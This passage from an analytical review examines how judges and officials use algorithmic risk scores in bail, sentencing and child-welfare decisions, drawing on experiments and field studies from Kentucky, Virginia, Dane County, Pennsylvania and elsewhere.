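Green and Chen left race and gender out of the formula, as developers of risk tools commonly do, but participants saw each defendant's race, as a judge would. Risk scores below the unaided group's estimate had about the same influence for Black and white defendants, but scores above it had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

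The difference looks smaller in percentage points. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. This gap of about one point was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the answers for each defendant, but it was when they counted every answer separately. The evidence for an unequal response is suggestive, and the effect would be small in a single case, though it could add up over thousands of cases.

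Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of estimates) than for white defendants (22%). Race had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for other facts. Participants tended to add risk for people with more arrests and convictions or a missed court date, and the Black defendants had more of these on average. The tool had already counted those facts, so participants were counting them twice. A judge could do the same, without any hostility towards Black defendants, by treating a high score and a long record as separate warnings.

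The score nevertheless made people's estimates more accurate for both groups. With a threshold of 50%, it lowered the overall false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, although the tool alone had a rate of 10.1%. Among people who saw the score, the false positive rate was still twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones (18.3% versus 9.0%). A court that looked only at average accuracy would count the tool as an improvement and miss the unequal responses.

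Participants were poor judges of their own performance and the tool's. Those who felt more confident performed worse, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its accuracy on the cases they saw. They were better at recognising how much the score had influenced them. This suggests that a judge's own account of a score's influence has some value, but a judge defending a sentence on appeal has a reason to hide that influence, which participants did not have.

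### Stereotypes and selective adherence

Selective adherence differs slightly from unequal influence because it depends on whether the advice matches a belief about a group. Two experiments on public-sector decisions tested it with predictions about teachers' performance. In the first, the prediction contradicted other evidence about a teacher, and participants learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, which the researchers took as evidence against automation bias.

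The experiment is good evidence that labelling advice as coming from an algorithm did not make participants more likely to follow it, but weaker evidence about whether they could resist bad advice. If people followed wrong advice from both sources equally often, the comparison would show no difference, even though every one of them had ignored evidence in the file.

The second experiment repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both human and algorithmic advice, so replacing the tool with an expert would not have solved the problem.

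In a later version of the experiment with Dutch civil servants, the researchers found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If they are right, selective adherence can fade when officials are alert to it, but might return once the scandal is forgotten. The civil servants' professional experience could also explain the result, and a single study conducted after the scandal cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

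### Scores that change the importance of risk

A judge needs an estimate of risk and has to decide how much risk justifies detention. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how the judge weighs risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this assumption with 2,140 members of the public. About half were given bail cases, and the other half were given applications for government home-improvement loans.

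Earlier experiments showed that risk scores can influence judges as well as lay people, at least in simulated cases. In one, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a score. In another, 340 judges who saw a score became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. These experiments could not establish whether the score changed participants' estimates of risk, the importance they gave to risk, or both.

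Suppose two judges each think a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court or being arrested, but only one has seen a risk score. If that judge detains the defendant and the other releases him, their estimates cannot explain the difference. The score may have led the first judge to give risk more weight relative to the defendant's liberty, job or ability to prepare a defence.

The obvious experiment would ask each person for an estimate and a decision, but asking about risk makes people think about risk, which could spoil the comparison. Green and Chen therefore divided the participants. Three quarters made decisions, and the rest estimated risk for the same set of people. In each group, some saw the tool's estimate and others did not. The researchers used the average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed. They then fitted this equation, leaving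 aside terms for repeated answers:

*log-odds of detention = a + b × risk + c × score shown + d × (risk × score shown)*

Log-odds express a probability in a form that suits this kind of calculation. "Score shown" is 1 for people who saw the tool's estimate and 0 for everyone else. If the tool changes only beliefs about risk, *c* and *d* should both be close to zero, because people who perceive the same risk will make the same decision. A positive *c* means people who saw the score were more cautious at every level of risk. A positive *d* means their decisions became harsher more quickly as the risk rose.

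In the bail cases, people who saw the score responded more sharply to rising risk, and in the loan cases they were more cautious throughout. The researchers simulated what would have happened if the tool had improved predictions and done nothing else. Compared with that simulation, the change in decision-making increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced government aid by 8.3%.

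The effect on bail is small, and it depends on using one group's risk estimates as a proxy for the beliefs of the people who made the decisions. People asked to estimate risk may question the tool's number, while people who only decide on release may accept it. The two groups' beliefs would then differ, and this difference would wrongly appear in the equation as a change in the importance of risk. Green and Chen call their measure a reasonable proxy, which seems fair, but their result is less certain than a direct measurement would be.

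A legislature could openly decide to give public safety more weight. If judges respond to scores as these participants did, showing them scores would have the same effect without anyone having voted for it.

### Human advice, machine advice and expertise

Differences in the alternatives people had explain why studies of trust in algorithms seem to contradict each other. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. The true weight was 164. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. The weight on advice, which measures how far people moved their guesses toward it, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the earlier participants, a small to medium effect.

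In the best-known research on algorithm aversion, participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and a person's, often their own. They became less willing to choose the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants who hadn't seen its mistakes chose it more often than the human estimate. Logg and colleagues point out that other writers have cited this work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it did not find. People may also reject an algorithm because they overrate their own judgment, in which case they would reject a human adviser just as quickly.

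Judges usually work in conditions that favour aversion. A judge compares the score with her own view of the case, and a release that ends in a violent crime is much more memorable than one that goes well. Professional experience may add to the aversion. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This is a reason not to assume that experts defer more or use advice better, although guessing someone's weight is very different from deciding on bail.

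Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the available evidence as showing modest effects and no sign of over-reliance. Their conclusion, which rests partly on field research, fits the small share of changed answers in the bail experiment better than it fits Green and Chen's 0.61. Even if the average effect is modest, there can be a serious problem for some defendants, because a judge who usually ignores scores may still follow one when it is wrong or confirms a prejudice.

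Whether a tool gives predictions or recommendations may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, an article on algorithms and bail, the economist Alex Albright argues that researchers need to separate the effects of the two. A judge who sees a prediction that 34% of similar people will be arrested must still decide whether 34% is too high. A recommendation to detain already includes an answer to that question, and may also give her something to point to if a different decision goes wrong. Green and Chen's participants saw only percentages, so their experiments don't show how a county's judges would respond to a matrix that turns the same percentages into recommendations.

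## What judges did when courts introduced risk scores

The main evidence on how judges respond to risk scores in real cases comes from Kentucky, Virginia, Pennsylvania and Dane County, Wisconsin. Dane County is the only one of these places where researchers used a nearly random method to choose which cases came with a score.

### Kentucky's return to old habits

Kentucky has used some kind of formula in bail decisions since the 1970s and made its use mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the 2011 law's effects. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept (2020) reports. The rise was larger for people the tool rated as low or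 moderate risk.

The share of people who left jail before trial rose only a little. That rise can differ from the 13 points because some defendants would have paid bail. If a man's family would have found $500 for his bail, releasing him without it counts toward the 13 points but doesn't change the share who leave jail.

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the 13-point rise had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Missed court dates and crime before trial had increased. Supporters of risk scores hope that the scores will help judges choose better whom to release, so that they can release more people without more crime. Kentucky did not achieve that. But the increases do not prove that judges chose badly, because releasing more people usually leads to more missed hearings and arrests even when judges pick the safest of those they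 used to detain.

Stevenson compared decisions before and after a law, so anything else that changed in Kentucky around 2011 could account for part of the rise. Judges already had access to a formula before 2011, so the study measures the effect of requiring them to consider a score rather than of giving them one for the first time. The requirement may have mattered more than the scores themselves. A judge worried about press coverage can say that the law made her consider the score, and this excuse is most useful when the law is new and widely discussed.

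#### Race and overrides

The economist Alex Albright studied how Kentucky's judges treated Black and white defendants after the reform. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports Albright's finding that judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial release. Stevenson, by contrast, found that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities.

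Differences between counties could explain why two researchers reached different answers about Kentucky. Suppose that after the law, judges in a mostly white county raise the share of defendants they release without bail from 50% to 70%, while judges in a county with many Black defendants stay at 50%. The statewide racial gap in release rates grows even though each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. A researcher who compares defendants across the whole state will find that wider gap, but one who compares defendants within each county will not. On either account, Black defendants would get less of the benefit.

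Albright's comparison also depends on how similar the defendants were. Researchers can match defendants on age, charge and record, but not on what a lawyer said at the hearing. Such unrecorded facts could explain the unequal overrides only if they were worse for Black defendants on average, and nobody has shown that they were.

### Who gained from departures in Virginia

Virginia tried a risk tool at sentencing in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002, mainly to find low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. In a policy brief on Virginia and Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that many judges in both states ignored the risk tools' recommendations. Both states had adopted risk assessment explicitly to reduce the number of people behind bars.

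Stevenson and Doleac published a fuller study of Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, in 2024. Judges there often departed from the tool's recommendation, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when they did. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool implied, while being Black was associated with longer sentences.

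Young defendants benefited most obviously when judges departed from the tool. Pruss notes that following it would have lengthened their sentences, because youth raises the score. A judge might agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still give him a short sentence because she thinks his age makes him less to blame, and that this matters more than his risk. The number of overrides in Virginia therefore includes disagreements about both risk and the purpose of a sentence. A legislature that wanted judges to follow the tool more often would in effect be asking them to punish young people more.

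The same freedom harmed Black defendants, who received harsher sentences than other people with the same risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against members of another group may be the cause. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and people with the same score can differ in ways the researchers could not see, such as how badly a victim was hurt.

Even so, Virginia's judges gave the tool some weight. Pruss mentions sharp differences between the sentences of people whose scores fell near the cut-off for "low risk". This is good evidence of influence because two offenders one point apart have almost the same record and almost the same chance of reoffending. If the one just below the cut-off gets a noticeably lighter sentence, the label is the most likely reason. The tool's effect can therefore be modest across all cases but large for someone who misses the cut-off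 by a point.

The tool's influence on judges decreased over the years, as it had in Kentucky. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation to divert. Sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that the prisoners, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had locked up the more dangerous people in each score group, for reasons missing from the data, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

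### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County's trial avoids many of these problems because the same court decided cases with and without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) during the same months. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge the printout with the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which numbers were pending.

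Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, using only each arrested person's first hearing. A later preprint, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), provides counts for comparing the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendation in both groups. Staff worked out the recommendation even when the judge did not see it.

| | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
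|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

According to the counts, judges agreed with the PSA about 76% of the time when they had the printout and 70% of the time when they did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate with the printout.

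The printout caused the increase of 5.6 points. By coincidence, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found the same net shift when lay people predicted reoffending in their bail experiment, and the starting levels were similar. The match proves little because the two tasks were so different, but it does not support the idea that judges are much more or much less suggestible than the public.

The judge imposed cash bail about equally often with and without the printout, but on somewhat different people. The printout made the judge harsher when the tool recommended cash bail. It also appears to have made the judge slightly more lenient when the tool recommended a signature bond, although that difference could be due to chance. A county that checked only its total number of cash-bail orders would have concluded that the PSA had no effect.

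#### How the researchers counted mistakes

A judge can err by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or by giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to commit a crime. Researchers can count only the second kind of error, because nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved without it.

Random assignment can avoid this problem. In an invented example, two groups have 100 defendants each, and the judge gives signature bonds to 75 people in each group. Without the printout, 15 of those 75 commit a new crime and 60 do not. With the printout, 12 commit a new crime and 63 do not.

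The judge has made three fewer lenient mistakes. Because chance decided who went into which group, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. With the printout, three more of these people got one, so three fewer had to find cash for no good reason. The printout has prevented six mistakes per hundred cases, even though the total number of harsh mistakes in each group remains unknown. In symbols:

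*change in all mistakes = change in lenient mistakes − change in correct signature bonds*

In the example, that is −3 − 3 = −6.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the preprint, found no statistically significant change in lenient mistakes, harsh mistakes or total mistakes. The same held for white and non-white defendants and for men and women. In a rough calculation from Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts, the printout was associated with about 1.7 fewer mistakes per hundred cases when the outcome was any new crime, 0.8 more when it was a missed court date, and 2 more when it was a new violent crime. These differences look like chance because they are small and go in different directions.

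The trial could still have missed a small improvement. If the printout changed six decisions in every hundred, all for the better, mistakes would fall by six per hundred, but the rough calculation for new crimes has a margin of error of about seven per hundred in either direction. The researchers adjust their own estimates for each defendant's record, which should narrow the margin, and describe those estimates as relatively precise. But a tool that changes few decisions can prevent only a few mistakes, so a trial must be very large to distinguish it from a useless tool.

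#### Women, men and the limits of one county

Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout affected women and men differently, although the PSA does not use gender. The judge imposed cash bail on 21% of women without the printout and 16% with it. For men, the share rose from 26% to 28%, and the judge became stricter with those who had high scores. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences.

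The result for women is based on very few cases, and Imai and colleagues rightly call the evidence suggestive. Among white women, judges ordered cash bail at nearly the same rate with and without the printout. The fall came from cases involving non-white women, where judges ordered it in 17 of 81 cases without the printout and 6 of 73 with it.

The trial's most serious weakness may be that the same judge decided cases in both groups. After a few hundred printouts, a judge can learn that a pending charge or a missed hearing raises the score, and can apply this to defendants who come without a printout. Decisions in the two groups would then become more similar, hiding some of the tool's influence. The researchers assumed that the printout in one case did not affect decisions in others. To make this assumption more credible, they used only first arrests, so the judge had no old score to remember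 for a defendant but could still remember how the formula works.

The trial also covers only one county, and its results are provisional. Random assignment ended in 2019, but Ben-Michael and colleagues used about 40% of the enrolled cases in the analysis they published in 2025. They present it as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result.

### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

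In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to create a risk tool to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. The commission spent almost a decade on it. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public statements about the plan, most of them hostile, and it gradually removed the parts people objected to. It changed the predicted outcome from rearrest to reconviction and stopped showing judges the score.

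The tool that courts began using in July 2020 adds up points for facts such as age, gender and previous convictions, to a maximum of 18. The judge does not see the points or the total. If the tool rates the defendant as low or high risk, a small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", which is meant to suggest ordering a presentence report. Otherwise the box reads "NA".

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties, along with probation officers and current and former commission employees. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the box, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a presentence report. Five called the tool "useless" or "worthless". The commission's own figures support their view, because judges ordered presentence reports at the same rate before and after the tool was introduced.

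Most judges had already decided how often to order these reports, and nearly half found them unhelpful. In several counties, a report contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. Ordering one can also delay sentencing by 60 days or more. For a minor offender waiting in jail, the delay might be longer than the sentence. One judge refused to keep people in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

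Many judges had barely heard of the tool. Some asked Pruss, who interviewed them, to show them where the box was on the form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. All but two had some mistaken belief about it, such as thinking that it showed them a score. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Another judge was logged in to an online training session on a different subject during the interview.

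Dislike of algorithms seems to have played a smaller part. About half of the judges worried that a formula would miss a defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias, but these concerns mostly came up later in the interviews. Many judges wanted more data at sentencing, including evidence on which sentences reduce reoffending. Even the four who advocated risk assessment in general had little use for this version. Nine said that judges do not like being told what to do, though all nine said they were exceptions.

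Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17% agreed to take part. Those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, so neglect of the tools may be even more common among judges overall. People who are interviewed cannot always tell what has influenced them, but the unchanged number of reports makes the judges' accounts easier to believe.

Pruss, who has campaigned against such technology, cites the case in arguing that risk tools should be abolished because they use scarce money and have shown no benefit. The cost argument is fair when applied to Pennsylvania's tool. But the tool gave judges neither a prediction nor a recommended sentence, and its suggestion concerned a document that many of them considered a waste of time. Their indifference to it is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a plain statement that a defendant has a one-in-three chance of reconviction.

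### Pooling the studies

A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that use of the tools was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If courts jailed 40% of defendants without a tool, the odds of jail would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.63 gives 0.42, or a jail rate of about 30%. If the starting rate were 10%, the same odds ratio would reduce it to about 6.5%. Jailing ten fewer of every hundred defendants would be a major change for a county, though the review describes these reductions as small.

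Viljoen and colleagues considered the evidence weak overall and found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies. A county often adopts a risk tool because its officials want fewer people in jail. The same officials may also be asking prosecutors to request less bail, or hiring staff to remind people of their court dates. Anyone who compares the county before and after will then attribute the effects of all these changes to the tool. In Dane County, where random assignment isolated the effect of the scores, the rate of cash bail hardly changed. We would expect that result if other reforms, rather than the scores, produced much of the improvement elsewhere, although Dane County's tool and judge may also have been atypical.

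Lawson and colleagues separately reviewed 21 articles in 2024 and found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they also complained about the shortage of good studies. Their finding seems to conflict with the reports of harsher overrides for Black defendants in Kentucky and Virginia. Averages over many places can hide a disparity in some of them, so a court cannot rely on the review for assurance about its own judges.

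### Catalonia and the meaning of rare overrides

Prison staff in Catalonia use the RisCanvi tool to rate prisoners' risks, such as violence or reoffending, and can change its ratings. They reportedly do so rarely, which seems to be the opposite of what happened in Virginia. The exact rate needs confirmation before it can be compared with the American figures, but even a rate of a few per cent would not prove that staff defer to the tool.

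Suppose staff review 1,000 ratings and change 30. If they had formed their own opinions first, they might have disagreed with the tool in 40 cases. That would mean they deferred to it in ten cases and otherwise judged independently, usually agreeing with it. Or they might have disagreed in 300 cases and deferred in 270. The records would show 30 changes either way.

Staff can also influence a rating through the answers they enter into the tool. If the tool uses a psychologist's judgment of whether a prisoner is impulsive, a prisoner she considers dangerous will tend to get a high rating, and she then has no reason to override it. The low number of overrides would reflect her influence on the ratings at least as much as her deference to them.

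Staff who leave a rating unchanged also haven't decided anything about the prisoner's liberty. They may accept that a man is "high risk" and still support a day's leave to see his dying mother. An override in Catalonia is a correction to the risk rating, whereas in Dane County it was a bail order that differed from the recommended one. To test whether Catalan staff defer to the tool, researchers could ask a random half of them to write down their own rating before seeing the tool's, then compare their final ratings with those of the other half.

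High override rates can look like strong independence, but they can mislead in the same way. Dane County's judge departed from about a quarter of the recommendations when given the printout, and would have departed from about 30% without it. The recommendation therefore removed close to a fifth of the disagreements.

### Has the research ruled out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They argue that the fading influence of risk scores in Virginia should reassure lawyers who fear automation bias. They acknowledge that the good studies cover only a few tools in a few mostly American settings, and that their literature search was not exhaustive.

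Their description of the average effect is fair. Kentucky's 13-point change is an exception, but a law accompanied it and much of the change wore off. American judges generally do not simply follow point scales, as the many recommendations that made no difference in Virginia and Pennsylvania show.

The conclusion about over-reliance is weaker because it comes mainly from studies that were not designed to detect it. To detect automation bias, researchers would have to find cases where the score was known to be wrong and check how often the judge noticed. The studies of Kentucky, Virginia, Dane County and Pennsylvania instead measured how often judges agreed with a tool, how their decisions changed or what they thought of it. A judge who ignored half of the correct scores but followed every incorrect one would look sceptical in all four studies.

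The tools studied also cover a narrow range. Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County used scores that a judge could compare with a criminal record in the same file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately excluded software that summarises documents. Results from point scales do not show how often an official would notice that such a summary had left something out.

The judges in these studies may not be typical of the officials who receive automated advice. One in Pennsylvania told Pruss that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot", and most saw their own discretion as a strength. An immigration caseworker may have neither a judge's independence nor lawyers in the room to dispute the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which workload and personal thinking style affected how people responded to automated advice. If heavy workloads make people rely on a tool, the field studies left out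 the officials most likely to do so.

The scores' influence may not keep declining over time, even among judges. The judges in Kentucky and Virginia had years of practice without a mandatory score, so they had old habits to return to. A judge who starts today in a county that has used the PSA for a decade may never have set bail without it.

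## When departing from the tool helps and when it harms

Judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Pennsylvania often disregarded their risk tools. If accuracy is the only aim, letting judges override a tool is better than binding them to it only if their overrides are, on the whole, more accurate than the recommendations they replace. But overrides can also serve other aims. Virginia's judges, for example, gave young offenders shorter sentences than the tool implied, and such a choice can be defended without showing that it reduces crime.

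Bail decisions are the best ones for testing accuracy because, in some jurisdictions, the law lets judges consider only whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Researchers call either event pretrial misconduct. A sentencing judge who departs from a risk score may be thinking of retribution or deterrence, so a later arrest does not prove her wrong.

### The selective labels problem

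Suppose a tool recommends releasing each of 100 defendants, and a strict judge detains 50 of them anyway. Of the 50 she releases, five miss court or are arrested. She believes the 50 she detained were more dangerous, but the court's records can't confirm this, because people in jail have no chance to skip a hearing. If five of them would also have missed court or been arrested, she chose no better than chance, but if 30 would have, her overrides prevented a great deal of harm.

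This is called the selective labels problem because the outcome, which data scientists call a label, exists only for people whom a judge selected for release. Stevenson and Doleac avoided the problem in their Virginia simulation by assuming that judges could not identify the more dangerous people within a score group, but whether judges can do so is the point in dispute.

A better method is to compare judges who are randomly assigned cases. If a more lenient judge gets another 100 defendants whom the tool would release, the two groups should be about equally risky.

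| Who decides | Released | Misconduct | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 50 of 100 | 5 | 10% |
| Lenient judge | 75 of 100 | 9 | 12% |
| Tool (estimated) | 100 of 100 | 14 | 14% |

The last row comes from drawing a straight line through the two judges' results and extending it to the point where everyone is released. If 14 of the 100 would get into trouble, nine of them are among the people the strict judge detained. She picked out riskier people (18% of those she detained, against 10% of those she released), but she jailed 41 harmless people to stop those nine. The estimate depends on the line staying straight. If the last 25 people, whom even the lenient judge would detain, are far more dangerous than the rest, the estimate is too low. It is more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line is then extended less far.

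### Bail judges compared with a machine-learning model

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used random assignment to compare bail judges with a machine-learning model. They tested a range of assumptions about how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released. In their simulations, letting the model decide reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The model could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

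Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" in these figures mostly means failure to appear, although violent crime also fell in the simulations. The judges' errors followed a pattern. They released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and detain low-risk people facing a serious charge. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk, not just from the next most dangerous people.

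A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges. It had learned their habits, including the bad ones, but applied them consistently. This suggests that inconsistency accounts for some of the judges' errors, and that even a tool that only imitates their decisions would help them somewhat.

A judge who looks mistaken may instead care about something the researchers did not measure, or know something missing from the data. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out the conditions under which researchers can rule out these explanations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he applied his test to the same bail data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The other judges may make them too. Substituting an algorithm's decisions only where judges erred systematically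 gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Replacing all their decisions gave ambiguous results, because whether this helped depended on how much misconduct a society will accept to keep one more person out of jail.

These results are for software that makes the decisions itself. A court that used the same model only for advice would get just part of the benefit, because judges would override some of its good recommendations. Most courts also use simple point scales rather than models like this.

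### Judges who beat their tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides in 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives two scores from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for anyone with the top score for risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain (lenient overrides) and 12% of the recommendations to release (harsh overrides). Because the tool seldom recommended detention, harsh overrides were still slightly more common, at about ten in every hundred cases compared with eight or nine lenient ones.

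A judge can override a tool for two reasons. She may agree with its ranking of defendants but want a stricter or more lenient threshold, for example detaining people who score 5 as well as those who score 6. Or she may disagree with the ranking and think that a particular defendant who scores 6 is safer than one who scores 3. Only the second type of override tests her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They estimated the missing outcomes by extending a line across judges, as in the example above.

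About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 15%. The result barely changed when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones, so it is hard to attribute to judges caring about one kind of misconduct more than another.

According to the study, 69% of the judges did worse than a random draw would have. Of the people whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimated rate for all defendants, including those detained, is 14.7%. These averages imply a risk of roughly 9% for the detained group, which would mean that judges jailed safer people than they released. But only 17% of defendants stayed in jail, so a small error in the estimate for all defendants becomes a large error in the estimate for those detained. Their true risk could plausibly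 be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20%. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is much more certain than the comparison with chance.

#### What the better judges seem to use

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. Luck does not seem to explain this, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for statistical noise). The better judges overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

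The better and weaker judges treated the facts in the tool's formula similarly, so the difference probably lies in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, which were weak predictors of risk. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, both of which did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less to race.

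The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone already on pretrial release had allegedly committed a murder, rape or similar crime. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not fall. The drop was concentrated among non-white defendants and people the tool rated as low risk. These overrides put more people in jail with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

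There are two reasons to be cautious about this description of good judges. Angelova and colleagues could not identify the best judges individually, so for these comparisons they counted a judge as "high-skill" if the probability that she did worse than the tool was below 90%. The group therefore includes some judges who probably did worse. The high-skill judges also ordered drug treatment, supervision and no-contact conditions more often, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the high-skill judges' better results may partly reflect those conditions rather than whom they chose to release.

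Hearings in this city were also unusually limited. Judges generally decided from the pretrial report before speaking to anyone, then announced the decision to the defendant over video. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender added little. Supporters of discretion usually have in mind a judge who listens to the defendant's explanation of a missed hearing, but these judges rarely asked for one. The study shows that most of them misused the few extra facts on a form, but it can't show how they would have used what they learned in a fuller hearing.

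### Why the PSA did worse than the judge in Dane County

The randomised trial in Dane County seems to show the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used its data to compare the judge's decisions without the printout to the PSA's recommendations alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA alone made more mistakes than the judge about who would reoffend and had a higher false positive rate, so it was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail.

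In the trial's cases without a printout, the tool was harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of them, while the judge ordered it in 25%. Most defendants stay out of trouble, so a rule that sets cash bail for more people will usually set it for more harmless people, even if it ranks defendants well by risk.

Invented results for 100 defendants, 30 of whom would commit a new crime on a signature bond, show how this can happen:

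| Who decides | Cash bail | Would have offended | Harsh mistakes | Lenient mistakes | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Tool, current threshold | 36 | 15 | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| Tool, higher threshold | 25 | 11 | 14 | 19 | 33 |

The tool in this example is slightly better than the judge at identifying people who would offend, but at its current threshold it makes more mistakes than the judge. It would make fewer if its threshold were set to require cash from 25 people, the same number as the judge. The judge in Dane County may therefore have done better than the tool because of the county's matrix rather than the PSA's points. The published comparison does not settle this, because it tests the recommendation as the county wrote it. Angelova and colleagues instead held the release rate constant, so the two studies' findings can both be right.

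For a defendant, though, the recommendation matters more than the scores behind it. If a matrix recommends cash bail too often, a judge who ignores it helps the defendant, no matter how well the scores rank people.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

None of these studies shows what officials do when a software fault makes a score wrong, but researchers were able to study this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call alleging abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. For a time, the database wrongly returned zeros for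 some facts about a family, so some scores were too low or too high.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Staff ordered an investigation in 66% of the cases marked mandatory, but in only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake.

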